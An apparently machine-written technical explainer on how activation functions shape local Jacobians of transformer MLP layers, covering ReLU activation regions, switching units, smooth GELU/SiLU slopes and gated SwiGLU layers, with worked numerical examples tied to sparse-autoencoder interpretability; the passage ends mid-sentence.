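# Activation regions and gating in neural network MLP layers, and what they limit in local Jacobians

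## Jacobians, MLP layers and sparse features

The Jacobian of a neural network layer is a table of slopes that shows, for one particular input, how fast each output of the layer changes as each number in the input changes. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use Jacobians to work out which parts of a layer's input a given part of its output depends on. The slopes describe very small changes around that one input, and they may not hold for larger ones because the layers of a language model are not linear. How the slopes change with the input depends on the layer's activation function. In ReLU layers, they stay constant throughout a region of inputs and jump at its border. In the gated layers that most recent language models use, they change continuously.

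### The MLP layer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of attention and MLP layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers write FFN, for feed-forward network) process each token's vector separately. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes each layer as adding its output to the vector it received. The running total, which passes from layer to layer, is called the residual stream.

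A plain MLP layer consists of two matrices with an activation function φ between them:

f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The first matrix W₁ has one row for each hidden neuron, or unit. A unit takes a weighted sum of the input's entries, adds a bias to get a number z, and applies φ to z to get its activation. The second matrix W₂ has one column for each unit. The layer's output is the sum of these columns, each scaled by its unit's activation, plus a bias. A layer usually has several times more units than input entries. One layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 10,240 units, according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026).

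Without φ, the two matrices would multiply out into a single matrix and the layer would be linear everywhere. All of its curvature comes from what φ does to one number at a time. Three choices matter here:

- ReLU returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.
- GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below z.
- SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies z by its sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0 and 1.

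All three leave large positive inputs almost unchanged and map large negative ones to roughly zero. Between these extremes, ReLU has a corner, while the other two curve smoothly and dip slightly below zero. A gated layer adds a third matrix, which gives each unit two weighted sums. The layer applies the activation function to one sum and multiplies the result by the other.

### What a slope predicts

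SiLU is a convenient example of how a slope can predict changes in output well or badly. At z = 0 its value is 0 and its slope is one half, so the slope predicts that any change in z changes the output by half as much.

| Change in z, from 0 | Predicted change in output | Actual change in output |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.05 | +0.052 |
| +1 | +0.5 | +0.731 |
| +4 | +2 | +3.928 |
| −4 | −2 | −0.072 |

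For the smallest step, the prediction is off by about 5 percent. For a step of +4 it is about half the true change, and for a step of −4 it is almost 28 times the true change.

A slope of zero can be misleading, because larger changes in the input may still affect the output. SiLU, for example, has zero slope at its minimum, near z = −1.28, but raising z by 3 from there raises the output by about 1.74.

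A layer has many inputs and many outputs, so it has many slopes. The Jacobian J(x) collects them: the entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ, the rate at which output i changes when input j changes and all other inputs stay fixed, taken at the input x. It gives a linear approximation around x, the local map:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

For the plain MLP layer, the chain rule gives the Jacobian in closed form:

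J(x) = W₂ D(x) W₁

D(x) is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope φ′(z) of every unit at the input x. The two weight matrices are fixed after training, so only D varies with the input. Its diagonal entries are 0 or 1 with ReLU and range from about −0.1 to 1.1 with SiLU.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A Jacobian between raw entries of the residual stream would be hard to interpret, because a single entry seldom represents anything a person could name. Individual units are usually thought to be little better, because they tend to be "polysemantic", meaning that one unit activates on many unrelated concepts. Interpretability researchers have therefore moved to features, which are directions in the space of activation vectors. The further a vector extends along a feature's direction, the more strongly the feature is present. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace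 in Language Models*, a paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, mentions directions for a word's part of speech, the number of characters in a line of text, and the Golden Gate Bridge.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to find these directions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form. An encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which yields a list of latents much longer than the vector. A decoder rebuilds the vector as a sum of dictionary directions, one per latent, each weighted by its latent. Training makes the reconstruction more accurate while pushing most latents to zero, so each reconstruction combines only a few directions.

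The TopK rule enforces that sparsity by keeping the k largest latents and setting the others to zero. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used k = 32 for Pythia-410m, an open research model with 410 million parameters, and gave the SAE 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries. The rule also acts as a switch, because a change to the activation vector can push one latent out of the top k and bring another in.

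A latent is only a candidate feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs that differed only in their random seed learned mostly different features. Any arbitrariness in the dictionary therefore carries over to a Jacobian between latents.

A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, whereas an SAE reproduces the same activation vector it receives. Dunefsky and colleagues built theirs as an MLP with one hidden layer of ReLU units, far wider than the original, and trained it with penalties on the squared error and on the sum of the activations. Each hidden unit, or latent, has an encoder direction that determines how strongly it activates and a decoder direction that it adds to the output. Researchers can then substitute the transcoder for the original layer when they trace a computation through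 the model.

### Why researchers want a sparse Jacobian

SAEs can describe what is present before and after an MLP layer, but not how the layer computes one from the other. Farnik and colleagues therefore put one SAE on the layer's input and another on its output. They then took the Jacobian from the input latents, through the decoder, the MLP and the second encoder, to the output latents. Each entry relates one input latent to one output latent. They trained the pair of SAEs to make most entries close to zero, because a person can follow a computation with few connections. They compare this to a Python function, which is manageable with five arguments but nearly impossible to reason about with 32,000.

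Using Jacobians also saves compute. The direct way to test a connection is to change or replace an activation, run the model again and observe the result. Doing this across a whole model takes a lot of compute, so several groups have used linear approximations instead. A Jacobian is one such approximation, and for a plain MLP layer, Farnik and colleagues derive a form that needs only three matrix multiplications and a few elementwise operations. TopK reduces the computation further, since only latents that are on at the current input get a slope. With k = 32, each token has at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 nonzero entries, compared with about a billion entries in the full Jacobian between two dictionaries of 32,000 latents. An entry outside this block is zero because at least one of its two latents was off, so it doesn't show whether the layer connects the two features.

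Inside the block, researchers take a near-zero entry to mean that the output feature does not depend on the input feature. Whether that inference is sound depends on why the entry is small. For a plain MLP layer, the entry between input latent j and output latent i is a sum over units k:

Jᵢⱼ = Σₖ (eᵢ · oₖ) φ′(zₖ) (wₖ · dⱼ)

Here dⱼ is the decoder direction of the input latent, wₖ is unit k's row of W₁, oₖ is its column of W₂, and eᵢ is the encoder direction of the output latent. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for sparse interactions between SAEs, derives a product of the same form. The two dot products depend only on the weights, and together they determine how strong the path through unit k could be. The slope φ′(zₖ) determines how much of that strength applies at the current input.

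If the weights of every path are close to zero, the entry will be small at all inputs and the connection is missing. But the entry can also be small because the units on the strong paths happen to be flat at this input, as SiLU is at the bottom of its dip or ReLU is for any negative z. A larger change to the input can move those units off the flat part and open the path. Strong positive and negative paths may also cancel, but only until the slopes change. The Jacobian entry is the same in all three cases. Farnik and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse Jacobian does not by itself establish that a computation has few connections, although few connections do guarantee a sparse Jacobian. They respond with empirical tests of how linear the relations between latents are.

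Dunefsky and colleagues object that the slope between two features depends on the input. Suppose an experiment on one text shows that a feature for Polish surnames, present before the MLP layer, activates a later feature. On another text, a feature for English surnames might also activate the later feature, or the Polish feature might be present while the later one stays off. The slope from the first text doesn't show whether either would happen. Averaging over many inputs gives a more general figure, but they argue that it loses information about how much the connection matters on any single input. They built transcoders to avoid having to choose between single-input and averaged measurements.

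Other researchers average Jacobians deliberately. *Verbalizable Representations* computes them from a middle layer of a model to its last layer and averages them over a thousand prompts. Its stated reason is that a single prompt's Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with how the concept is used in that prompt. Both groups assume that one input's Jacobian does not describe the model.

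### Three ways to move away from the input

The doubts about Jacobians are about three separate questions, and evidence on one does not carry over to the others. A toy function of two features, y = a × b, shows how the questions differ. At a = 1 and b = 1, y is 1 and the slope with respect to each feature is 1.

1. Does the slope hold for a large change to one feature? To test this, vary one input latent, keep all the others fixed, and plot one output latent. The resulting curve is a one-latent slice. In the toy function the slice is perfectly straight: raise a from 1 to 3 and y rises by 2, exactly as the slope predicts.
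2. Does it hold when several features change together? Raise both a and b from 1 to 3, and y goes from 1 to 9. The two slopes predict a rise of 4 and the actual rise is 8. The missing 4 is the product of the two changes, and no slice along a single feature would reveal it.
3. Does it hold at another input? The slope with respect to a is equal to b. At an input where b = 0 it is zero and a appears to be disconnected from y, while at an input where b = 5 it is 5.

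So a function can be exactly linear along each slice tested, and its Jacobian at one input can still give wrong predictions for joint changes and for new inputs. The example is relevant to real networks because a gated layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Conversely, if a layer's Jacobian were the same at every input, the layer would be linear up to a constant, and the Jacobian would correctly predict the effect of changes of any size.

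Which question matters depends on how the Jacobian will be used. Deleting a single feature is a large change to one latent, while deleting a group of features, or replacing an activation vector with one from another text, changes many latents at once. A wiring diagram meant to describe the model, rather than its behaviour on one sentence, needs slopes that also hold on inputs where they haven't been measured.

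### Which models use gated layers

The answers may also differ between plain and gated layers, and much of the evidence comes from plain ones. Farnik and colleagues worked with Pythia models, whose MLP layers have two matrices, as in GPT-2. They noted that most language models of the last few years use gated linear units instead. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) traces the change from ReLU in the original transformer to GELU in BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and then to SwiGLU, the gated layer built on SiLU.

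SwiGLU is now the usual choice in open models. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, describe gated units, and SwiGLU in particular, as the default MLP block of modern language models. *Prox* (2026) names Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. The Gemma family is also gated but uses GELU instead of SiLU, according to *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026). The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) compares its model with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 and finds that SiLU is the only component they all share, though the comparison covers the activation function and not the gate.

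*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses SwiGLU inside a mixture of experts, where a layer holds many small MLPs and a router selects a few of them for each token. The smaller of its two versions has 256 such experts in each layer and runs six for each token, plus one that is always on. A change in the input can therefore change which experts run, as well as the slopes inside each one. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from NVIDIA, uses the square of ReLU instead of SiLU in its expert layers. The slope of this function is zero for negative z and proportional to z for positive z.

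## Why a ReLU layer is exactly linear in one region and changes when a unit switches

In a ReLU layer, the local map is exactly right up to a boundary whose position follows from the weights. Unit k is on if its weighted sum plus bias, zₖ = wₖ · x + bₖ, is positive, and its activation is then zₖ. Otherwise it is off and its activation is 0. The diagonal matrix D(x) from the previous section therefore holds a switch for each unit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and the layer becomes

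f(x) = W₂ D(x) (W₁x + b₁) + b₂

A small enough change to x moves no unit across zero. D(x) then stays the same, and the Jacobian W₂D(x)W₁ is simply the matrix that multiplies x. It can also be written as a sum over the units that are on:

J(x) = Σₖ oₖwₖᵀ, for all k that are on at x

Here wₖ is unit k's row of W₁ and oₖ is its column of W₂. Row i of the matrix oₖwₖᵀ is wₖᵀ multiplied by the i-th entry of oₖ, so the matrix has rank one. The Jacobian of a ReLU layer is a sum of these fixed matrices, one for each active unit, and the input only determines which units are active.

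An activation region is a set of inputs that turn on the same units. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) defines it by one inequality per unit, zₖ > 0 if the unit is on and zₖ ≤ 0 if it is off. Inside the region D is constant, so J and the offset c = W₂Db₁ + b₂ are constant too. The layer equals Jx + c at every input in the region, so the local map correctly predicts the effect of an input change of any size that ends in the same region.

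The inequalities also make the region convex, so a straight line between any two inputs in the region stays inside it. Running the layer at both ends of an input change and comparing the two activation patterns is therefore enough to tell whether the same Jacobian applies throughout the change.

### A layer with three units

A layer with two inputs, three units and one output is small enough to work through completely:

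y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The three units are the x₁ unit, the x₂ unit and the sum unit. Their input weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their biases are 0, 0 and −1, and their output weights are 1, 1 and −2. Each unit can be on or off, which allows eight patterns. The pattern with only the sum unit on never occurs, because x₁ + x₂ can't exceed 1 when neither input is positive. Each of the other seven patterns has its own region.

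| Units that are on | y in this region | Slope in (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | (0, 0) |
| x₁ | x₁ | (1, 0) |
| x₂ | x₂ | (0, 1) |
| x₁ and x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) |
| x₁ and sum | 2 − x₁ − 2x₂ | (−1, −2) |
| x₂ and sum | 2 − 2x₁ − x₂ | (−2, −1) |
| all three | 2 − x₁ − x₂ | (−1, −1) |

At the input (0.3, 0.3), the sum unit is off, y is 0.6 and the slope is (1, 1). At (0.9, 0.9), all three units are on, y is 0.2 and the slope is (−1, −1). Moving from the first input to the second raises each coordinate by 0.6, so the slope at (0.3, 0.3) gives a predicted rise in y of 1.2, to 1.8, but y falls by 0.4. The slope is exact for the first third of the way, until the sum unit switches on.

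### What one switch changes

Only the sum unit switches between these two inputs. Turning it on adds its output weight times its input weights, −2 × (1, 1) = (−2, −2), to the slope. The table shows the same change in two other places where this unit turns on, from (1, 0) to (−1, −2) and from (0, 1) to (−2, −1).

In *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) prove that in a network with one hidden layer and no biases, if unit k turns on and no other unit switches, the local map changes by oₖwₖᵀ wherever the input crosses that unit's boundary. Turning the unit off subtracts the same matrix. Biases shift the boundary but do not appear in the Jacobian, so the result also holds for layers that have them.

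Because the matrix has rank one, a switch changes the layer's response only along the output direction oₖ, and only in proportion to how far the input moves along wₖ. Moving parallel to the boundary leaves zₖ unchanged, so the slope in that direction is the same on both sides. In the example, the slope for raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount is zero both just before and just after the sum unit turns on.

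One switch can still change many entries of a Jacobian between sparse autoencoder latents. When unit k switches, the entry from input latent j to output latent i changes by (eᵢ · oₖ)(wₖ · dⱼ), as the formula in the previous section shows, so the entries for all pairs of latents with a path through unit k change together.

The output is continuous at a boundary even though the slope jumps. When unit k turns on, the formula for the output gains the term oₖzₖ = oₖ(wₖ · x + bₖ), which is zero on the boundary because zₖ is zero there. The change in the offset, oₖbₖ, therefore cancels the change from the slope, oₖ(wₖ · x), on the boundary. In the example, the formula changes from x₁ + x₂ to 2 − x₁ − x₂, and both give 1 where x₁ + x₂ = 1. The trading firm Jane Street, in a blog post that draws such functions as folded surfaces, notes that a ReLU network could not learn a function whose pieces do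 not meet at the boundary.

Continuity also limits how wrong the local map can be just past a boundary. Suppose a unit turns on during a change δ. The local map left it out entirely, so the prediction misses its new activation, zₖ(x + δ). If the unit turns off instead, the local map keeps following zₖ below zero although the activation has stopped at 0. The gap is |zₖ(x + δ)| in both cases, which gives an exact correction for a single layer:

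f(x + δ) = f(x) + J(x)δ + Σₖ |zₖ(x + δ)| oₖ, for all k that switched

At (0.9, 0.9) the sum unit has z = 0.8, so the correction is −2 × 0.8 = −1.6, which brings the prediction of 1.8 to the true output, 0.2. A unit that barely crosses zero adds almost nothing to the error, and the errors from several units can cancel, so the number of units that switched is a poor measure of the prediction's error.

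### The distance to a boundary

Unit k switches where wₖ · x + bₖ = 0, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in general. The shortest way there is straight along wₖ. Each unit of distance in that direction changes zₖ by ‖wₖ‖, the length of wₖ, so the distance is

|wₖ · x + bₖ| / ‖wₖ‖

At (0.3, 0.3), the boundaries of the x₁ and x₂ units are each 0.3 away. The sum unit has z = −0.4 and a weight vector of length √2, so its boundary is about 0.28 away. The Jacobian is exact in every direction within the smallest of these three distances. At (0.9, 0.9) that radius is about 0.57, which is again the distance to the sum unit's boundary.

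The value of zₖ alone does not give the distance to unit k's boundary. Multiplying the unit's input weights and bias by ten and dividing its output weights by ten makes zₖ ten times larger, but does not change the boundary, the layer's function, or the matrix oₖwₖᵀ.

Changing one feature moves the input in a fixed direction, and the distance to a unit's boundary in that direction is usually longer than the shortest distance to it. Along a direction d of length 1, the input reaches unit k's boundary after a step of |zₖ| / |wₖ · d|, provided the step moves zₖ toward zero. If the unit's weights are nearly perpendicular to d, the unit may not switch when the feature changes, even if the input is close to the boundary.

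### Slopes of zero that do not last

At (−0.5, 0.3) the x₁ unit and the sum unit are off. The slope in x₁ is 0, so the Jacobian shows no connection from x₁ to y. Moving x₁ to 0.5 turns the x₁ unit on and raises y from 0.3 to 0.8. The zero slope is correct for any decrease in x₁ and for any increase up to 0.5, the distance to that unit's boundary.

A slope can also be zero because two active paths cancel. Starting at (0.3, 0.3), raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by equal amounts leaves y at 0.6 as long as both units stay on. By (0.8, −0.2), the x₂ unit has turned off, so lowering x₂ no longer offsets raising x₁, and y has risen to 0.8.

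In a wide layer, many input directions can have zero slope at once, because the rank of J cannot exceed the number of units that are on. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) studies this at initialization, when each ReLU unit is on with probability one half. It gives a threshold of twice as many units as input entries, above which the MLP's Jacobian can have full rank. The usual expansion to about four times the input width exceeds this threshold, but an input that turns on fewer units than it has entries will always have directions with no first-order effect.

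Testing a connection with one large change can also miss it. With x₂ held at 0.3, y is 0.3 at both x₁ = −0.5 and x₁ = 1.4. Between those points, y rises to 1.0 at x₁ = 0.7, where the sum unit turns on, and then falls. The full one-latent slice shows that y depends on x₁, but the slope at the start and the total change do not.

### The average Jacobian along a path

Although the slope at one end may predict a finite change badly, the slopes along the whole path predict it exactly. If the input moves in a straight line from x to x + δ, then

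f(x + δ) − f(x) = J̄δ, where J̄ = ∫₀¹ J(x + tδ) dt

J̄ is the average Jacobian along the path. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and also holds for smooth activation functions. For a ReLU layer, the integral for J̄ reduces to a weighted sum because J takes only finitely many values along the path.

The sum unit turns on at (0.5, 0.5), one third of the way from (0.3, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.9). The total displacement is (0.6, 0.6).

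- In the first third the slope is (1, 1), and y changes by ⅓ × 1.2 = +0.4.
- In the remaining two thirds the slope is (−1, −1), and y changes by −⅔ × 1.2 = −0.8.

The two pieces add up to the true change, −0.4. The average slope along the path is (−⅓, −⅓), which isn't the slope at any point on it. The mean of the slopes at the two ends is (0, 0), which wrongly predicts no change.

In a single layer, each pre-activation zₖ changes at a constant rate as the input moves along a straight line, so each unit switches at most once. The average Jacobian along the path is J̄ = W₂D̄W₁, where the diagonal of D̄ holds the fraction of the path for which each unit is on. These fractions can be computed from the values of zₖ at the two ends, without tracing the path. In the example, they are 1, 1 and ⅔.

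*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) proves the corresponding result for deeper ReLU networks, assuming that the path crosses boundaries one at a time and never runs along one. The change in output is J̄δ, while the difference between the Jacobians at the two ends is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each crossing. Two inputs can have very different Jacobians and nearly equal outputs. The average Jacobian J̄ is also the basis of integrated gradients, a method that divides a change in output among the input entries.

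The identity also bounds the change in output without requiring us to trace the path. If no Jacobian in any region stretches a displacement by more than a factor K, then neither does their average, so the output can't change by more than K‖δ‖. The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant, and *LipBaB* (2021) explains that for a ReLU network it equals the norm of the Jacobian in one of its regions. In the example, the steepest slopes are (−1, −2) and (−2, −1), so K is √5, or about 2.24. The bound always holds, but it can be much larger than the actual change. Between (0.3, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.9), it allows y to change by up to 1.9, while y actually changes by 0.4.

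### Several layers

When ReLU layers follow one another, every hidden layer contributes its own matrix of switches. For a network with L weight matrices, *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) gives the Jacobian as

J(x) = W_L D_{L−1}(x) W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁(x) W₁

The Jacobian of a deep ReLU network is the same at all inputs that share an activation pattern, where the pattern lists the units of every hidden layer. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that the set of inputs sharing a pattern is convex at any depth. So if two inputs share a pattern, no unit switches on the straight line between them.

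Other properties of the single layer do not survive. Add one more unit to the example, so that the network's output is

g = ReLU(y − 0.4)

The boundary of this new unit is where y = 0.4, and its position depends on which earlier units are on. It follows x₁ = 0.4 where x₂ is negative, bending to x₁ + x₂ = 0.4 where both inputs are positive and to x₂ = 0.4 where x₁ is negative. Another stretch lies farther out, on x₁ + x₂ = 1.6 and its continuations. Hanin and Rolnick show that such a boundary bends only where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer.

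The jump in slope now varies too. Turning the new unit on adds (1, 1) at x₁ + x₂ = 0.4 but (−1, −1) at x₁ + x₂ = 1.6. Turning the sum unit on still adds (−2, −2) where the new unit is on and changes nothing where the new unit is off. Each switch still adds or removes a rank-one matrix, but its two vectors depend on which units are on in the layers before and after.

A unit in a later layer can also switch twice. On the straight path from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9), the new unit turns on at (0.2, 0.2), the sum unit turns on at (0.5, 0.5), and the new unit turns off at (0.8, 0.8). The patterns at the two ends differ in one unit, although three switches took place. Armenta uses the number of units that differ between the ends as an easily computed lower bound on the number of crossings. Here g and its slope are zero at both ends, but g reaches 0.6 halfway.

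The distance formula still applies if we replace wₖ with the unit's gradient in the current region. At (0.3, 0.3) the new unit has z = 0.2 and gradient (1, 1), so its boundary is about 0.14 away. Adding this unit halves the radius within which the Jacobian is exact. For a single unit, the formula may give the distance to a point that the boundary misses because it bends where another unit switches, but the smallest value over all units is still the correct radius.

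In a transformer, each MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, so if Jₗ is the Jacobian of block l's MLP branch, the Jacobian of the whole block is I + Jₗ, where I is the identity matrix. For two MLP blocks in a row, the Jacobian is (I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁. The last term is the effect that passes through both layers, and a switch in either layer changes it. Everett also includes the normalization step that rescales the residual stream before each MLP layer. That step divides by a quantity that depends on the input, so it is not linear even when no unit switches. Within a region, the MLP layer is therefore exactly linear in the input to W₁, but the complete block is not linear in its own input.

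### Activation regions and linear regions

Two activation regions can have the same local map, in which case crossing from one to the other doesn't change the Jacobian. Hanin and Rolnick therefore distinguish activation regions from linear regions, which are the connected pieces that remain after removing every input where the gradient is discontinuous. They prove that a network never has more linear regions than activation regions, and that each linear region is, up to its boundaries, a union of activation regions.

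Activation regions and linear regions differ, for example, when a whole layer is off. Wherever the added unit is off, g is zero regardless of the earlier units. The network for g has 13 activation regions, and the added unit is off in 7 of them. Four of these meet at the origin and merge into one linear region, and the three farther out merge into another, which leaves 8 linear regions. Two of the 8 have the same function, g = 0, in separate parts of the plane, so there are only 7 distinct linear functions.

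Stargalla and colleagues found six conflicting definitions of a linear region in use. Their example network of six units has seven regions under the activation-pattern definition and three regions under three of the others. Any published region count therefore needs to come with the definition used.

The effects of simultaneous switches can also cancel. Armenta gives the example ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1, which equals x. As x increases past 1, one unit turns on and the other turns off, but the function's slope stays 1. At x = 1 both units have input 0, where ReLU has no derivative. Such units are commonly counted as off, so the computed slope there is 0 instead of 1.

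Exact cancellation of this kind requires special weights. Hanin and Rolnick prove that two activation regions have different gradients for all weights except a set of measure zero, as long as every layer has at least one unit on in each region. We can therefore expect a new pattern in a trained layer to bring a new Jacobian. The lemma does not bound the size of the change. One switch changes the Jacobian by a matrix of norm ‖oₖ‖ ‖wₖ‖, which may be tiny compared with the summed contributions of the other units that are on. Two inputs can therefore lie in different regions and still have almost the same local map.

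## How smooth and gated units make the local map depend on the input

A ReLU unit keeps the same slope until it switches, but the slope of a GELU or SiLU unit changes whenever z changes, so a layer built from these units has no region where its Jacobian is exactly constant. Both functions are real-analytic, meaning they equal their Taylor series near every point. If such a function were a straight line over any interval, its higher derivatives would be zero there, so it would be a straight line everywhere. The argument extends to whole layers because sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) surveyed 18 large language models and found that all of them use analytic activations in their MLP layers. Nemotron 3 Nano, however, uses squared ReLU, which is not analytic.

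### GELU and SiLU without a gate

Far from zero, GELU and SiLU are nearly straight, with a slope of almost 0 on the negative side and almost 1 on the positive side. Most of the change in slope happens in a band around zero, which is about twice as wide for SiLU as for GELU.

| z | Slope of ReLU | Slope of GELU | Slope of SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.012 | −0.088 |
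| −1 | 0 | −0.083 | 0.072 |
| 0 | undefined | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.083 | 0.928 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.012 | 1.088 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.012 |

GELU's and SiLU's outputs differ in the same way. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows that for negative z, the magnitude of GELU's output is always below the standard normal density at z. At z = −3 that density is 0.0044, while SiLU's output is −0.142, more than 30 times as large in magnitude.

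For small steps, a smooth unit's output is easier to predict from its slope than that of a ReLU unit close to its corner. If z changes by Δ, Taylor's theorem limits the error to 0.25Δ² for SiLU and 0.4Δ² for GELU. At Δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.004, while for a ReLU unit that starts just below zero it can be almost 0.1. A large step can still take a smooth unit from one nearly straight part of its curve to the other, and the prediction is then as bad as in the earlier SiLU examples.

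*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) recorded 1.2 billion pre-activations in a trained GELU model and found 63 percent of them below −0.752, where GELU reaches its minimum. A separate estimate over three training runs gave 60 to 62 percent. Below the minimum, GELU's slope lies between −0.13 and 0, so a unit there responds weakly and in the opposite direction to a unit with positive z. It adds a small negative term to the Jacobian, while a ReLU unit at the same z would add nothing.

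### One SwiGLU unit

In a plain layer, smooth or not, a unit's slope depends on a single number, z. A gated unit has two. Lyu and colleagues list three versions, named after the activation function on the gate: ReGLU for ReLU, GEGLU for GELU and SwiGLU for SiLU. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes each unit by three weight vectors, one for the gate, one for the linear input and one for the output. Calling the first two g and u, and leaving out biases as many open models do, a SwiGLU unit computes

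h = SiLU(p) q, where p = g · x and q = u · x

Here p is the unit's gate input and q is its value. The product rule gives the gradient with respect to x:

∇h = SiLU′(p) q g + SiLU(p) u

The first term is the effect of changing the gate. It is g scaled by SiLU's slope at p times the current value q. When q is zero, a small change to the gate has no effect, and when q is negative, opening the gate lowers the output. The second term is the effect of changing the value. It is u scaled by the gate's current output, SiLU(p).

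The second term explains how a connection can be present in the weights and absent from the Jacobian. Suppose a feature's direction d affects the value but not the gate, so that u · d is large and g · d is zero. Adding an amount a of this feature changes h by exactly a SiLU(p)(u · d), whatever the size of a. The one-latent slice is a straight line, but other features set its slope through p:

- At p = −10, SiLU(p) is about −0.0005, and the feature has almost no effect.
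- At p = −1.28 it is −0.28, so the feature lowers h where an open gate would let it raise h.
- At p = 4 it is 3.93.

If a feature affects only the gate, its slice has the shape of the SiLU curve, scaled by q and therefore upside down when q is negative. If the feature affects both branches, the slice is curved even where SiLU is almost straight.

For a unit with p = 1 and q = 2, the output is 0.731 × 2 = 1.46, the slope in p is 0.928 × 2 = 1.86, and the slope in q is 0.73.

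| New p | New q | Predicted change in h | Actual change in h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2 | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| 1 | 5 | +2.19 | +2.19 |
| 3 | 2 | +3.71 | +4.25 |
| 3 | 4 | +5.17 | +9.97 |
| −3 | 2 | −7.42 | −1.75 |

The prediction is exact when only q changes. Lowering p to −3 closes the gate, and the output can't fall much below zero, so the starting slope predicts more than four times the true fall. When p and q rise together, the slopes predict about half the true rise, as they did for the toy function y = a × b.

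Closing the gate by lowering p from 1 to −3 also changes the sign of both slopes. At q = 2, the slope in q goes from 0.73 to −0.14, and the slope in p goes from 1.86 to −0.18. Raising q from 2 to 5 added 2.19 to the output when p was 1, but subtracts 0.43 when p is −3.

### The Jacobian of the whole layer

Let G and U be the matrices whose rows are the gate and value vectors of all units, and let W₂ be the output matrix. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, give the Jacobian of the SwiGLU layer as

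J(x) = W₂ [diag(SiLU(Gx)) U + diag(SiLU′(Gx) ⊙ Ux) G]

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The plain layer had a single diagonal matrix that depended on the input, and the gated layer has two. Each unit still contributes a matrix of rank one, its output column oₖ times a row vector. In a plain layer the row vector always points along the unit's input weights and only its length varies. In a gated layer it is a mixture of gₖ and uₖ, and its direction turns as p and q change.

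The entry between input latent j and output latent i becomes

Jᵢⱼ = Σₖ (eᵢ · oₖ) [SiLU′(pₖ) qₖ (gₖ · dⱼ) + SiLU(pₖ) (uₖ · dⱼ)]

In a plain SiLU layer, the factor that depends on the input always lies between −0.1 and 1.1, so the weights alone limit how large a Jacobian entry can become. In a gated layer, the factors SiLU′(pₖ)qₖ and SiLU(pₖ) can grow with the input, so the limit also depends on the normalization step before the layer, which rescales x to a length of √d in a model with d residual entries. This keeps |qₖ| to at most √d times the length of uₖ, a far looser limit than 1.1.

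Jaca and colleagues measured this Jacobian in every layer of a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its largest stretching factor was above 1 in all layers and grew toward the end of the network. They also derived a formula that estimates the average squared stretching as the sum of a gate term and a value term, each weighted by the size of its weight matrix and the mean square of its input-dependent factor. The estimate closely matched the measured values except in the second and third layers, where a few unusual tokens raised the average.

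Another experiment in the study changed one token's embedding slightly and tracked the difference through the whole network. In the middle layers, the size of the difference was proportional to the size of the initial change raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where a linear response would give a power of 1. The same analyses gave qualitatively identical results on a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Jacobians can therefore describe how very small changes grow, even through many gated layers. In the study's text-generation runs, these changes had a length of 0.00025 to 0.0005, but deleting a feature usually moves the activation vector much further.

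### ReGLU and bilinear layers

With ReLU in place of SiLU, the gate has exact regions again. A unit with p ≤ 0 outputs zero, and a unit with p > 0 outputs

h = p q = (g · x)(u · x)

This is quadratic in x, so its gradient, q g + p u, changes with x even when the activation pattern of the gates stays the same. Two inputs with the same pattern share a Jacobian in a plain ReLU layer, but generally not in a ReGLU layer. For ReGLU, we therefore cannot determine whether the local map at one input also applies at another just by checking which gates are on.

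A quadratic function is still easy to correct. As long as no gate switches,

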